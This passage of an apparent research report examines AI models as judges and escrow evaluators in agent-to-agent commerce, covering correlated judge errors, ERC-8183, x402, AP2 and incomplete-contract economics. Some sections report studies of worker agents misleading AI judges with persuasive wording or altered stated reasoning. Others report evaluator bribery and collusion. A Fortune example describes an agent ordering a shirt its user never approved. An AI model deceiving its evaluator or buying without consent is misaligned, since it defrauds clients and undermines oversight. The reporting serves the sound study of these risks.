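Some evaluators did not always give a usable verdict. GLM-5.3 gave none for 39 of the 120 answers, in 38 cases because it reached its 1,024-token limit. Other models surrounded the score with text that the payment program could not read. Sun and colleagues then tried a looser rule that extracted the score whenever it was unambiguous. Across the 14 models and two panels, this produced 67 more payments, but 40 of those were for poor answers.

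The same evaluator can also score the same work differently. When Sun and colleagues repeated 12 requests, every local model gave the same result each time, but one commercial model did so for only 7 of them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models choose the better of two answers, then repeated the test with the order swapped. MiniMax-M2.7, one of their stronger judges, changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts. Replacing a model with a newer release didn't reliably improve accuracy. A contract that relies on an AI evaluator should therefore specify the model version and its instructions, and the client should test any replacement.

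### Why seven evaluators can count as fewer than two

A panel of AI evaluators may be more reliable than a single one, because several evaluators are less likely to all make a given mistake, but the panel helps less if their mistakes are related.

Suppose each of n evaluators is wrong with probability e. If their errors are independent, the share of wrong votes has a variance of e(1 − e)/n, which shrinks as the panel grows. Now suppose the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means the two evaluators always err together. Each pair then adds a covariance of r × e(1 − e), and the variance becomes:

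e(1 − e) × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

A panel of m independent evaluators would have a variance of e(1 − e)/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent evaluators that the panel is worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Seven evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 7/4, or 1.75, independent evaluators. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so no panel with that correlation is worth more than two independent evaluators.

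This number measures how much the vote varies, which doesn't fully determine how often the majority is wrong. In an example from Sun and colleagues, all the evaluators rely on a common source with probability r and give the same answer, which is wrong with probability e. Otherwise they err independently, each with the same probability e. If e is 0.2 and r is 0.5, a panel of seven is wrong about 11.7 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent for seven independent evaluators. Even an unlimited number of evaluators would be wrong 10 percent of the time, because half the time they would all rely on the common source, which is wrong 20 percent of the time.

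Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated the errors of nine models from seven companies were. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items, and its best member alone on 71.8 percent. A panel of independent evaluators with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94 percent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, the figure would be about 0.02 percent.

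Asking one model repeatedly gives similar results. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) collected 16 votes at a time from a single model on the results of marketing experiments. Yang, Hou and Yang took up to five votes from small Qwen models on which of two answers followed instructions better. The smallest model's accuracy rose only from 46.3 percent with one vote to 48.2 percent with five.

| Study | Panel | Correlation | Equivalent number of independent votes |
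|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *The Judge Knows When It Knows* | 16 votes from one model | 0.34 to 0.51 | 1.9 to 2.6 |
| Kota | 3 models | 0.53 to 0.69 | 1.4 |
| Yang, Hou and Yang | 5 votes from one Qwen model | 0.94 to 0.97 | just over 1 |

A more accurate panel doesn't necessarily make more independent errors. On a different test, where Kohli's panel was right 92.7 percent of the time, its nine votes were equivalent to only 2.0 independent ones. Combining the votes by weighting the models by accuracy, or by statistically estimating each one's error rates, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and one with independent errors.

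Sun and colleagues also formed panels of one, three, five and seven from their eight local models. The median number of poor answers approved stayed between 44 and 45 of 72 at every panel size. The range narrowed from 19–67 for single models to 42–50 for panels of seven, so a larger panel mainly protected the client from choosing an unusually bad evaluator. Shared errors only partly explain why the median barely changed. Five of the eight models approved more than half of the poor answers on their own, and a majority of lenient evaluators will approve poor work even if their errors are independent.

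The voting rule mattered more than the size of the panel.

| Panel | Rule | Poor answers approved (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | Its own verdict | 19 |
| Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B | Both must approve | 17 |
| The same two and Ministral 3 3B | All three must approve | 13 |
| The same two and Ministral 3 3B | Two must approve | 34 |

Gemma's vote added almost nothing. It did not vote against any of the 17 poor answers, and the other two poor answers dropped out only because Gemma gave no usable verdict on them. Adding Ministral meant the panel approved fewer poor answers when all three models had to agree, but it also approved fewer good ones and more often failed to reach a decision. When two votes were enough, adding Ministral doubled the number of poor answers approved.

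### AI models as arbiters of disputed facts

UMA's token holders face a similar task when they settle disputes on Polymarket. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models with web access on 259 disputed questions that UMA had already settled. Each model answered every question three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA on 232 questions (89.6 percent), Qwen Max on 231 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 228. Two versions of GPT-4o agreed on 203 and 185.

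These figures measure how closely the models matched the token holders' vote, which may be wrong. On a question like the Ukraine mineral deal, a model that correctly found that no deal had been reached would be counted as wrong. The models may also have known some of the outcomes. Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before each vote, but reported no filter to enforce this and no check for answers in the training data. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how the models would handle a new dispute.

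The researchers also asked four models to predict which questions would lead to disputes, using only the wording of the rules and the dates. Their accuracy ranged from 40 to 57 percent, when guessing would give 50. A marketplace probably couldn't rely on these models to find terms likely to cause disputes before anyone signs a contract.

Kota did more to keep known answers out of the test. It used 1,189 questions from Kalshi, with Kalshi's rulings as the correct answers. All of them closed in or after May 2025, a date chosen to fall after the models' training data ended, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation for the results. Each model received the same web sources, up to ten per question, and a filter excluded anything published more than a day after the market's resolution date. The paper calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano in the text but GPT-4o in the tables.

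| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.2% |
| OpenAI model | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by the models' stated confidence | 83.4% |
| Majority vote after reading one another's reasoning | 76.1% |

If three models of this quality made errors independently, their majority vote would be right about 91 percent of the time. These three often made the same mistake because they had the same inadequate evidence. For example, all three wrongly answered no when asked whether the S&P 500 share index had risen above 6,699.99 during a certain period, because the sources contained only earlier forecasts. Accuracy varied by subject, from about 93 percent on sports to 58 percent on companies.

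In Kota's experiment, models that read each other's reasoning changed 45 correct answers to wrong ones and 43 wrong answers to correct ones, a net loss of only two. Most of the drop in the final result must therefore have been present in the first round, before any discussion. The experiment shows that discussion didn't help, but it is weak evidence for Kota's explanation that confident models caused the drop by talking others out of correct answers.

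### When the worker tries to persuade the evaluator

Nobody in the Kalshi experiment was trying to mislead the models. A paid worker has a motive to do so, because the worker earns 10 dollars if the evaluator approves, and also chooses much of what the evaluator reads. Advani found that AI judges mistook confident closing language for success even when the agents they judged had no such motive.

Deliberate persuasion can also sway AI judges. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 AI judges on scoring solutions to mathematics problems. Persuasive wording raised the scores that all 14 gave to incorrect solutions. GPT-4o was the least affected, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2 percent.

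The effect can be much larger when an evaluator reads the worker's account of a long task. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested AI judges on 800 records of agents using websites. Changing an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions or what it saw, raised the rate of false approvals by up to 90 percent. Better instructions and more computing power for the judge reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

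Filtering out obviously persuasive language is unlikely to solve the problem, because an explanation that reads like a neutral description can be just as misleading. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each explanation contained. Across 41 techniques, these ratings had almost no relationship to how far the explanations misled the judges.

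Larger bonds make evaluators more expensive to bribe but no harder to mislead. If several evaluators share a weakness, a worker that finds it can mislead them all at once, and an operator with many copies of that worker can exploit it on every job. A panel of similar models is therefore less reliable against a deceptive worker than its accuracy on ordinary work suggests.

### Giving the evaluator evidence

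An evaluator is harder to mislead if it relies on records of what happened instead of the worker's description. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests how much these records help, using a simulated customer-service desk. A script handled 100 cases correctly, and a program then created 300 faulty versions of these runs, each with one fault. In 200 of them, the final reply to the customer was the same as in the correct run. For example, the agent might have issued the right refund without checking that the customer was eligible.

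A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of these 200 faults, depending on their type. It flagged the corresponding correct runs just as often, so its flags didn't distinguish faulty work from correct work. It raised 33 false alarms across all 100 correct runs. If 5 percent of jobs were faulty, about 9 percent of its flags would be right.

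When Mohammadi gave the same model the full record and told it to check every step, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the correct runs. It detected fewer of the faults when it had the full record but was told to judge only the reply. The step-by-step evaluator was still poor at checking the reply itself. When Mohammadi added one of four false promises to some replies, it always caught one of the four but almost never caught the other three. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter model was useless as an evaluator because it flagged every correct run, even with the full record.

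Real work contains subtler and more varied faults than these, and 100 correct runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6 percent. Still, it is useful for a client choosing an evaluator to compare its verdicts on faulty work and on the correct version of the same work, because this shows whether the evaluator found the fault or just rejects a lot of work.

An evaluator can also gather evidence itself. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 516 records from 155 tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office software. Some judges could use tools to search the web or inspect the final state of the files. Each judge received an F1 score out of 100, which falls when the judge approves failed work or rejects successful work. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The best judge without tools, Gemini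 3 Pro, scored 75.1, so inspecting the work can make up for using a weaker model. Allowing more tool use raised scores further, but longer reasoning did not reliably do so.

Some evidence may be missing even if the evaluator looks for it. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that missed an agent's success because they relied too heavily on the last screenshot or because the change wasn't visible on the screen. On four sets of phone tasks, judges chosen for their performance on other sets were right 86 to 92 percent of the time.

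The evidence also has to come from a source the worker can't alter. In the supplier job, the client could give the evaluator the contracts, the list and the log from its own file server, but leave out the worker's summary. The evaluator could then read a random sample of contracts and look for omissions.

### Using different models and human reviewers

Choosing an evaluator from a different company than the worker's model removes one source of bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found preferences linked to model family in all four families it tested. But models from different companies can still make correlated errors. In Kohli's data, the average error correlation was 0.39 for models from different companies and about 0.44 for models from the same one. Each of the three most closely correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each of the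 seven companies reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes to 1.9.

A client may do better spending its money on one good evaluator than on a panel. On two of Kohli's three main sets of questions, the best single model clearly beat the panel, by 84.2 to 77.7 percent on one and 91.2 to 88.7 percent on the other. The client needs some jobs with known answers to identify the best model, and it can create them by planting faults in finished work.

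People make more varied mistakes than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human judges were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. People are too expensive to judge every small job, but disagreement among models can help a client decide which jobs to send to people. In Kota's experiment, the majority was right 88.3 percent of the time when all three models agreed and 57.8 percent when they split. The models' stated confidence was useful only when they agreed. When they agreed and their average confidence was high, they were right 97.9 percent of the time.

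The table shows what this would cost if a person spent 20 minutes on each remaining question at 12 dollars an hour.

| Questions the models settle alone | Share of questions | Accuracy on those questions | Average human cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 82.9% | $0 |
| Unanimous | 82% | 88.3% | $0.71 |
| Unanimous and confident | 47% | 97.9% | $2.11 |

If the people were always right, the strictest rule would leave errors in about 1 percent of all questions. Kota set the confidence threshold at the median for these same questions, so the rule may do worse on new ones. A high threshold can also leave the models very few cases to decide. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, two models were unanimous across all their votes in only 21 percent of cases, and even then they agreed only modestly with the actual results.

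If people review only the jobs on which the models disagree, they also miss the errors that the models share, including any that a worker has deliberately caused. A client can guard against these by having a person recheck a random share of the approved jobs. This share can be small if the worker has posted a large bond.

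## How escrow contracts turn a verdict into a payment

A program must act on an evaluator's verdict before any money moves. Under ERC-8183, a proposed standard for jobs between agents, a smart contract holds the client's payment, then pays the worker or refunds the client according to one evaluator's decision. The most visible payment protocols for agents confirm that a buyer authorized a payment but don't check the work.

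### The life of a job under ERC-8183

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) defines six states for a job. Suppose the client uses the standard to buy the $10 list of renewing supplier contracts. The client creates the job in the Open state, with a written description, an evaluator and a deadline. It can name the worker then or later, for example after taking bids. The job then moves between states as follows.

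| Change of state | Who can make it | What happens to the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Open to Funded | Client, once the price is set | Goes into escrow |
| Open to Rejected | Client | Never left the client |
| Funded to Submitted | Worker | Stays in escrow |
| Funded to Rejected | Evaluator | Returns to the client |
| Submitted to Completed | Evaluator | Goes to the worker, less any fees |
| Submitted to Rejected | Evaluator | Returns to the client |
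| Funded or Submitted to Expired | Anyone, after the deadline | Returns to the client |

The Completed, Rejected and Expired states are final. The standard has no appeal process, and a worker whose list needs one correction cannot resubmit it under the same job. A participant in the public discussion of *ERC-8183* proposed allowing a job to move from Rejected back to Funded in such cases.

The contract stores the three parties' account addresses, the description, the price, the deadline and the current state. When submitting, the worker adds a 32-byte reference to the work, such as a fingerprint of the file. The evaluator may add another 32 bytes as a "reason", typically a fingerprint of its evidence. The list and the evaluator's notes stay off the blockchain, so the parties must arrange themselves how the list reaches the evaluator and the client.

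A client can also attach a hook, an extra program that runs before and after most steps. A hook might block workers with poor ratings or record the result in a reputation registry.

The standard's page still had a "Draft" label in late November 2026, but developers have begun to use the standard. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that the blockchain World Chain has adopted it, and that a toolkit for another blockchain, BNB Chain, combines it with dispute resolution based on UMA, which adds the appeal process that the standard lacks. OKX announced in *Co-authoring ERC-8183, the open standard for agent commerce* that its wallet team was joining as a co-author.

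It is unclear how much money passes through ERC-8183. ASPERN's *Test purchase*, a page of running totals from an analytics site, lists 411,662 jobs between agents on Base, worth about $1.0 million in total, or roughly $2.40 per job. The site does not show how many of those jobs used ERC-8183.

### What each party can lose

The client risks $10 and the worker risks $4 of computing, but the evaluator risks nothing because the standard doesn't require it to post a bond. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work as it likes, and they recommend reputation or staking for valuable jobs.

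They also argue that the escrow protects a worker who has started, because the client can't withdraw the money once the job is Funded. The worker loses this protection if the client names itself as the evaluator, which the standard allows. The client can then cancel while the worker is still reading, or reject the list and keep it. A worker could insist on an independent evaluator and send the list only to it, so that the client doesn't see the list until the evaluator approves it. A wrongful rejection would still cost the worker $4, but the client wouldn't get the list.

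A worker can bribe an independent evaluator. Sun and colleagues' survey *SoK* shows that an evaluator that has posted no bond and cares only about money will approve bad work for any bribe larger than the future income it puts at risk. Suppose an evaluator expects to earn $3 from later jobs. A worker that saves $4 by skimming can pay the evaluator slightly more than $3 and still come out ahead. On a $1,000 job, the necessary bribe is the same, but the gain from cheating may be hundreds of times larger. A new evaluator with no reputation to lose costs almost nothing to bribe.

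The worker may not need to bribe anyone. In an earlier survey of security in agent commerce, Mao and colleagues warn that one party can secretly operate both the worker and the evaluator, or flood a pool of evaluators with identities it controls.

Fees can also push a self-interested evaluator towards approval. The standard's sample code can pay the evaluator a percentage of the price, but only if the evaluator approves the work. With a 2 percent fee, an evaluator of the supplier list would earn 20 cents by approving and nothing by rejecting, so it would earn the most for the least work by approving without reading. Some developers in the *ERC-8183* discussion have switched their evaluator service, which runs on a test network, to a fixed fee per evaluation. They do not yet require evaluators to stake anything.

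The sample code creates two further risks. Under the written standard, the client states the price it expects when it pays, and the payment fails if the price has changed. The sample code omits this check and lets only the worker set the price, so a worker could raise it just before the client pays. The client could lose no more than the amount it had authorized the contract to withdraw. The worker's risk comes from the contract's administrator, who can raise the fees during a job until they take the whole payment, and can also replace the program.

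The worker's largest risk is that the evaluator delivers no usable verdict before the deadline. The client then gets its $10 back, and the worker gets nothing even if it read all 200 contracts. The evaluator may have crashed, run out of funds for transaction fees or produced an answer that the payment program can't read. When Sun and colleagues passed the verdicts of their AI evaluators and two panels through the escrow, 232 of 1,920 jobs (12 percent) ended in a refund at the deadline for lack of a usable verdict. A faulty hook can also leave the worker unpaid, because it can block every step except the refund.

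Another participant in the public discussion argued that payment should be the default, because disputes ought to be rare in a healthy market. The client would then have to object in time, and if the evaluator never responded, the client would lose $10 instead of the worker losing $4. One argument for this is that the client chose the evaluator and is better placed to replace it with a reliable one. But a worker that skimmed would also be paid whenever nobody checked its work.

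### What happened when evaluators misbehaved

Sun and colleagues ran the standard's escrow program, unchanged, on a private test blockchain. In each job, the worker had to compute the SHA-256 fingerprint of one of four documents, so a program could check the answer. They tested seven situations with each document, for a total of 28 cases.

In four of the seven situations, the work was good, and the evaluator approved it once, approved it twice, rejected it, or stayed silent. In the other three, the evaluator approved a wrong fingerprint, evidence about the wrong document, or a submission that someone had replaced. The researchers scripted the evaluator's behaviour in every case.

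The comparison covered three arrangements. In the first, whoever controlled the evaluator's account could approve or reject at will. In the second, the evaluator could only run a program that recomputed the fingerprint and paid if it matched. In the third, the worker could run that program too. A separate set of 12 cases tested approvals that came after the deadline.

| Who decides | Bad submissions paid (of 12) | Good submissions paid (of 16) | Late approvals paid (of 12) |
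|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, at its discretion | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Program that only the evaluator can run | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Program that the worker can also run | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The program alone did not help honest workers. An evaluator could no longer reject a correct fingerprint, but it could still decline to run the check and let the deadline pass, leaving the worker unpaid. Once the worker could run the check itself, all 16 good submissions were paid for.

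In the original escrow, an evaluator can still approve after the deadline as long as nobody has claimed the refund, so the money goes to whichever side gets its transaction onto the blockchain first. A worker that relies on running the check itself faces a similar race, because a rejection or refund that arrives first closes the job permanently.

These counts show what the escrow permits, but they don't measure how often it goes wrong in practice. Half of the good submissions went unpaid because the researchers scripted the evaluator to fail in half of those situations. The tests also had no platform or evaluator fees, an inactive administrator and prompt transaction processing. In a real market, evaluators would have reputations and customers to lose, and some would cheat more skillfully than a script.

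Running the check on a blockchain is also expensive. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. An ordinary approval used 81,523 units, while checking a fingerprint used 247,870 to 1,702,640, or 3 to 21 times as much, even though the longest document was only 42 kilobytes.

In a further test with real models, eight models each attempted eight fingerprinting tasks using software tools, and all 64 attempts computed the right fingerprint. Nine of the final answers, including all eight from the small model Qwen3.5 4B, did not fit the required format because of a few words of surrounding text. Under strict reading, those nine jobs expired unpaid although the work was correct. A more tolerant reader recovered all nine answers without changing any fingerprint.

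### Payment protocols that do not test the work

The x402 specification lists six checks that a facilitator makes before it accepts a payment on Ethereum-compatible blockchains. The buyer's signature must be genuine, the wallet must hold enough money, the amount must cover the price, the authorization must be within its valid period, its details must match what the seller asked for, and a simulated transfer must succeed. All six concern the payment, so a payment for useless data can pass them as easily as a payment for good data.

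Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses a different risk, that a shopping agent might buy something its user never approved. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy specific items, and a payment mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them. A user who is present signs both. Otherwise, the user signs a set of limits in advance, the agent signs the final purchase with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check the purchase against the limits. Each side then returns a signed receipt.

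This is stronger evidence of consent than an account login. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, using access to the store that the user granted weeks earlier. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, but none of those records links the charge to the user's instruction. Signed limits for each task would help if they correctly expressed what the user asked for.

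AP2 defines no test of what the merchant delivered, so it would not help a user whose shirt arrived missing a sleeve. Its mandates and receipts could serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 leaves the handling of disputes to others.

| Protocol | What the payer's side must establish | Test of the work | Remedy for bad work |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402, basic form | The buyer signed for the amount and has the money | None | None |
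| AP2 | The user approved the purchase, directly or through signed limits | None | Signed evidence for a dispute elsewhere |
| ERC-8183 | The client paid into escrow | Whatever the evaluator does | Refund, if the evaluator does not approve |

A developer promoting an evaluator service complained in the *ERC-8183* discussion that "everyone verifies the payment, nobody verifies the work". The description does fit x402 and AP2. A marketplace can combine the protocols, for example by using an AP2 mandate to authorize a deposit into an ERC-8183 escrow. The mandate would be good evidence that the client meant to pay, but the release of the money would still depend on the evaluator.

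### Paying before or after the work

Without an escrow, either the buyer or the seller has to go first. By default, an x402 seller has the facilitator check the buyer's authorization, does the work, collects the money and then sends the result. The documentation for one x402 library on Hex describes the same order and adds that the library does not collect payment if the service returns an error.

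Sun and colleagues compared this order with payment in advance, using the official x402 software on a private test blockchain. The service computed a document's fingerprint and recorded each completed request. The researchers deliberately caused failures at the points where each order seemed vulnerable.

| Order | Work done but unpaid (of 2) | Paid for but not done (of 2) | Payment used for a different request (of 1) |
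|---|---|---|---|
| Work, then payment | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Payment, then work | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Payment tied to the request, then work | 0 | 2 | 0 |

When the seller did the work before collecting payment, the payment could fail after the facilitator had checked it, for example if the buyer spent the money elsewhere in the meantime. The seller then went unpaid but withheld the response. Withholding the response protects the seller adequately if the buyer wants only information. It helps little if the request itself has an effect, such as sending a message or booking a room, because the buyer gets that effect without paying.

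When payment came first and the service failed, the buyer lost its money and got no service, and retrying did not help. Either risk is tolerable on a purchase of a few cents. On a larger job, escrow removes both risks but makes both sides depend on the evaluator.

Changing the order did not stop a payment for one request from being used for another at the same price. This is possible because, under the x402 specification, the buyer's signed authorization covers the payer, the payee, the amount, the valid times and a random number that prevents reuse, but not the item. Sun and colleagues fixed this by having the buyer also sign a fingerprint of the request. The fix ensures that the payment is for the right request, but it does not check whether the answer is any good.

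### Missing guarantees and ignored ones

If an x402 seller attaches a proof to its answer, the payment goes through whether or not the proof is valid. Sun and colleagues call this failure a "break", meaning that adequate evidence exists but the program that pays does not use it. They call it a "hole" if the evidence, or any way to obtain it, does not exist. An escrow whose only evaluator has stopped responding has a hole, because an honest worker has no other way to get its work approved.

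The two failures need different repairs. To fix a break, the payment program has to check a receipt, a record that ties the verdict to a particular task, output and acceptance condition. The program must confirm that all three match the job, that the right evaluator issued the receipt, and that the receipt is still valid. Otherwise a worker could collect payment for the supplier list with a genuine approval of some easier job. To fix a hole, someone has to build the missing part, such as a check that the worker can run. Making the payment program stricter would still leave an honest worker unpaid.

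To test how much repairs help, Sun and colleagues simulated eight set-ups that differed in whether payment required a receipt, whether a program could check the work, and whether verification and payment took place on the same system. They ran each set-up in 15 situations with seven combinations of repairs, for a total of 840 runs. Across the eight set-ups, there were 68 requirements to assess, such as refusing to pay for bad work and paying for good work on time.

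| Finding | Without repairs | With all repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement met | 9 | 16 |
| Ignored guarantee (break) | 3 | 0 |
| Missing guarantee (hole) | 18 | 12 |
| Neither met nor shown to fail | 38 | 40 |

The repairs eliminated every break but only a third of the holes. Eight of the remaining holes were failures to pay for good work by the deadline. The other four involved subjective work, in all four set-ups that included it, because only the designated evaluator could approve such work. The worker can't be given a check to run when no program can judge the work, as with the supplier list.

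Repairs can also leave gaps. The simulated worker could trigger a check after the evaluator had rejected its work or stayed silent. With this option, the number of situations in which good, checkable work had no usable approval fell from seven to five, out of 11. In the remaining five, the evaluator had approved the work, but its receipt named the wrong task, output or condition, had an invalid signature, or had expired. The stricter payment program rightly refused these receipts, but the worker could not trigger a new check because the rule did not cover defective approvals. A better rule would let the worker request a new check whenever it lacks a valid receipt, early enough to use the new one.

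For subjective work, the parties could name a second evaluator in advance or allow an appeal at a limited cost. If an evaluator can lose its bond for approving bad work but not for rejecting good work, its safest choice is to reject anything doubtful. Sun and colleagues raise this concern, and the same reasoning applies to not responding, which costs the evaluator nothing under ERC-8183.

### Why an approval does not show that the work was good

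A blockchain permanently records each ERC-8183 approval and the account that gave it. Sun and colleagues prove that it is impossible in general to tell from these records which workers do good work or which evaluators approve bad work.

The proof compares two jobs. In one, the worker submits a complete list of renewing contracts, and the evaluator approves it. In the other, the list omits contract 117, and the evaluator approves it anyway. ERC-8183 allows both, and both can leave identical records because the worker's reference to its submission can be an arbitrary label for a file stored elsewhere. Any method that examines only such records, however many it has, must therefore give the same answer for both jobs and be wrong about one of them.

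The argument fails if the records depend on whether the work was good. In the fingerprinting test, the escrow contract could pay only after a program had recomputed the right answer, so a payment proved that the result was correct. A fingerprint of the supplier list would prove less than that, but it would be more useful than a label because it fixes which file the worker submitted. Someone who later obtained that file and the 200 contracts could show that contract 117 was missing, although a stranger with only the ledger could not.

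Developers in the *ERC-8183* discussion want to make the records more informative by putting a standard fingerprint of the verification in the "reason" field. Anyone with the public inputs could recompute the fingerprint and confirm what the verifier checked. If the verifier checked a proof that a certain model ran, the fingerprint would not show that the model's answer was right.

The limits of these records matter because Crapis and colleagues recommend that reputation systems such as ERC-8004 count each completed job in the worker's favour. A worker with 500 completed jobs has 500 approvals, some of which may have come from lenient, careless or bribed evaluators. Existing ratings are even harder to connect to specific jobs. Sun and colleagues could read 219 feedback documents about agents registered on Ethereum, and none contained a task or job number in the places they searched. Two contained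 structured references to a payment, and one of those named the wrong blockchain.

A more useful record would link the task, the output, the acceptance condition, the evaluator's procedure and the payment. For subjective work, it would also need the evidence behind the judgment. In the supplier job, that evidence is the contracts the evaluator sampled and its reasons for accepting each entry. The client is unlikely to want this published, so the parties could store it privately and put only its cryptographic hash on the ledger. In a dispute, either party could give the evidence to an arbitrator, who could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it since the verdict.

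## Terms that no contract can fully specify

Suppose an arbitrator has the worker's list, the 200 supplier contracts and proof that nobody has altered them since the verdict. Contract 58 had a fixed term when the worker read it, so the worker left it off the list. An hour before delivery, the company and the supplier agreed by email to make the contract renew automatically. The arbitrator can establish all of this without knowing who should get the $10, because the agreement has no term for contracts that change during the job.

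Economists call this an incomplete contract. It leaves some circumstances unaddressed or depends on facts that no enforcer can verify.

### Why contracts have gaps

Contracts leave out some events because the parties don't foresee them, and others because writing a term for them would cost more than the term is worth. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but the parties probably don't intend the seller to have to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to have to pay for rotten peas.

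A third cause is a fact that both parties can see but neither can prove to the enforcer. According to Rubinstein and Wolinsky, Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) was probably the first paper to distinguish observable facts from verifiable ones. In its model, two firms sign a contract, and each manager then makes an investment that the contract cannot specify, either because it is too complex to describe or because no court could verify the manager's effort. Later the firms face production decisions that were also too complex to describe in advance. By then both managers know all the relevant facts and can easily agree on what to do, but they still have to agree on how to divide the gains.

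### The hold-up problem

Suppose an operator could adapt its agent to a client's unusual filing system. The adaptation would be worth $100 to the client over future jobs and nothing to anyone else. The parties can't yet describe those jobs, and no enforcer could tell a careful adaptation from a poor one, so the operator and client will have to bargain over the price after the operator has done the work. Assume they split the $100 equally.

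If the adaptation costs $40, the operator goes ahead because it receives $50 and gains $10. If the adaptation costs $60, the operator would lose $10, so it does nothing, and the parties lose the $40 of joint value it would have created. This is the hold-up problem, in which the operator can't recover its costs in the bargaining because it has already spent the money and the client knows that nobody else will pay.

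The client would willingly promise $80 in advance, which would leave each side $20 better off. But a promise to pay for "a good adaptation" is unenforceable, and if the client promised to pay for any adaptation, they would have to pay even for a worthless one.

The loss in this example comes from investments that nobody makes. Grossman and Hart assume that the parties have the same information and can renegotiate without cost, so the parties always make good use of whatever they have built. Nobody lies or hides anything, and better negotiation wouldn't help, so AI agents that can settle a price in seconds would have the same problem.

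### Giving one party control

The classic remedy is to decide in advance who controls what the contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart call this the residual right of control and equate it with ownership. In their example, a publisher orders a set number of copies of a book from a printer, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't cover a second run, the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens and can charge for agreeing.

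Control matters because it changes what each side can do if the bargaining fails. Suppose the operator owns the adaptation and could earn $40 by using it for other clients. It receives that $40 plus half of the remaining $60 of the $100 total, or $70, so it invests even at a cost of $60. If the client owns the adaptation instead, and could get $60 from it without the operator's help, they bargain over only the other $40. The operator then receives $20, which doesn't cover the $60 cost, so it won't invest.

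Client ownership has an advantage too, because the client keeps more of the return on its own investments, such as putting its files in order. Grossman and Hart argue that giving control to one party always takes it from the other, who then has less reason to invest. Control should go to the party whose unverifiable investments matter more.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership more narrowly, as the right to exclude other people from an asset. In one example, a chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a tycoon, but only aboard a particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split gives the chef 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef and the tycoon can hire another skipper and split the 240 equally. The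 chef receives 120, so he learns the cuisine.

The chef would also learn it if he owned the yacht himself. But suppose the skipper can spend 100 on planning better routes, which would add another 240. Then the chef and the skipper both have enough reason to invest only if the tycoon owns the yacht. The best owner may therefore be someone who makes no investment but whose cooperation everyone needs.

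When the worker is software, control means holding the passwords, signing keys and files that the agent needs to run. The operator is like the chef, and the client is like the tycoon. A company that controls an irreplaceable model or database is like the skipper who owns the yacht, because it can demand a share of the gains from other people's investments. If the operator can easily switch to another model, the model company loses that power.

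The choice of owner matters more for an AI agent than for a chef, because someone else can own the agent's skill, which is in its model, instructions and saved notes. The yacht's owner can dismiss the chef but can't keep his skill. A client that controls the agent's notes on its filing system can dismiss the operator and give the notes to another agent. An operator that expects this has little reason to pay for good notes. Sharing copies doesn't solve the problem, because once the client has a working copy, the operator has nothing left to withhold.

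Control can also be partial. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) describes a decision right as the right to choose from an allowed set of decisions. A client could let an agent choose among three approved subcontractors and spend up to $50, but keep every other decision for itself.

Payment programs also allocate control, because they always do something when the parties have left a question open. Under ERC-8183, for example, the worker bears the risk that the evaluator never responds, even if the parties never discussed it.

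### Replacing proof with an exchange of messages

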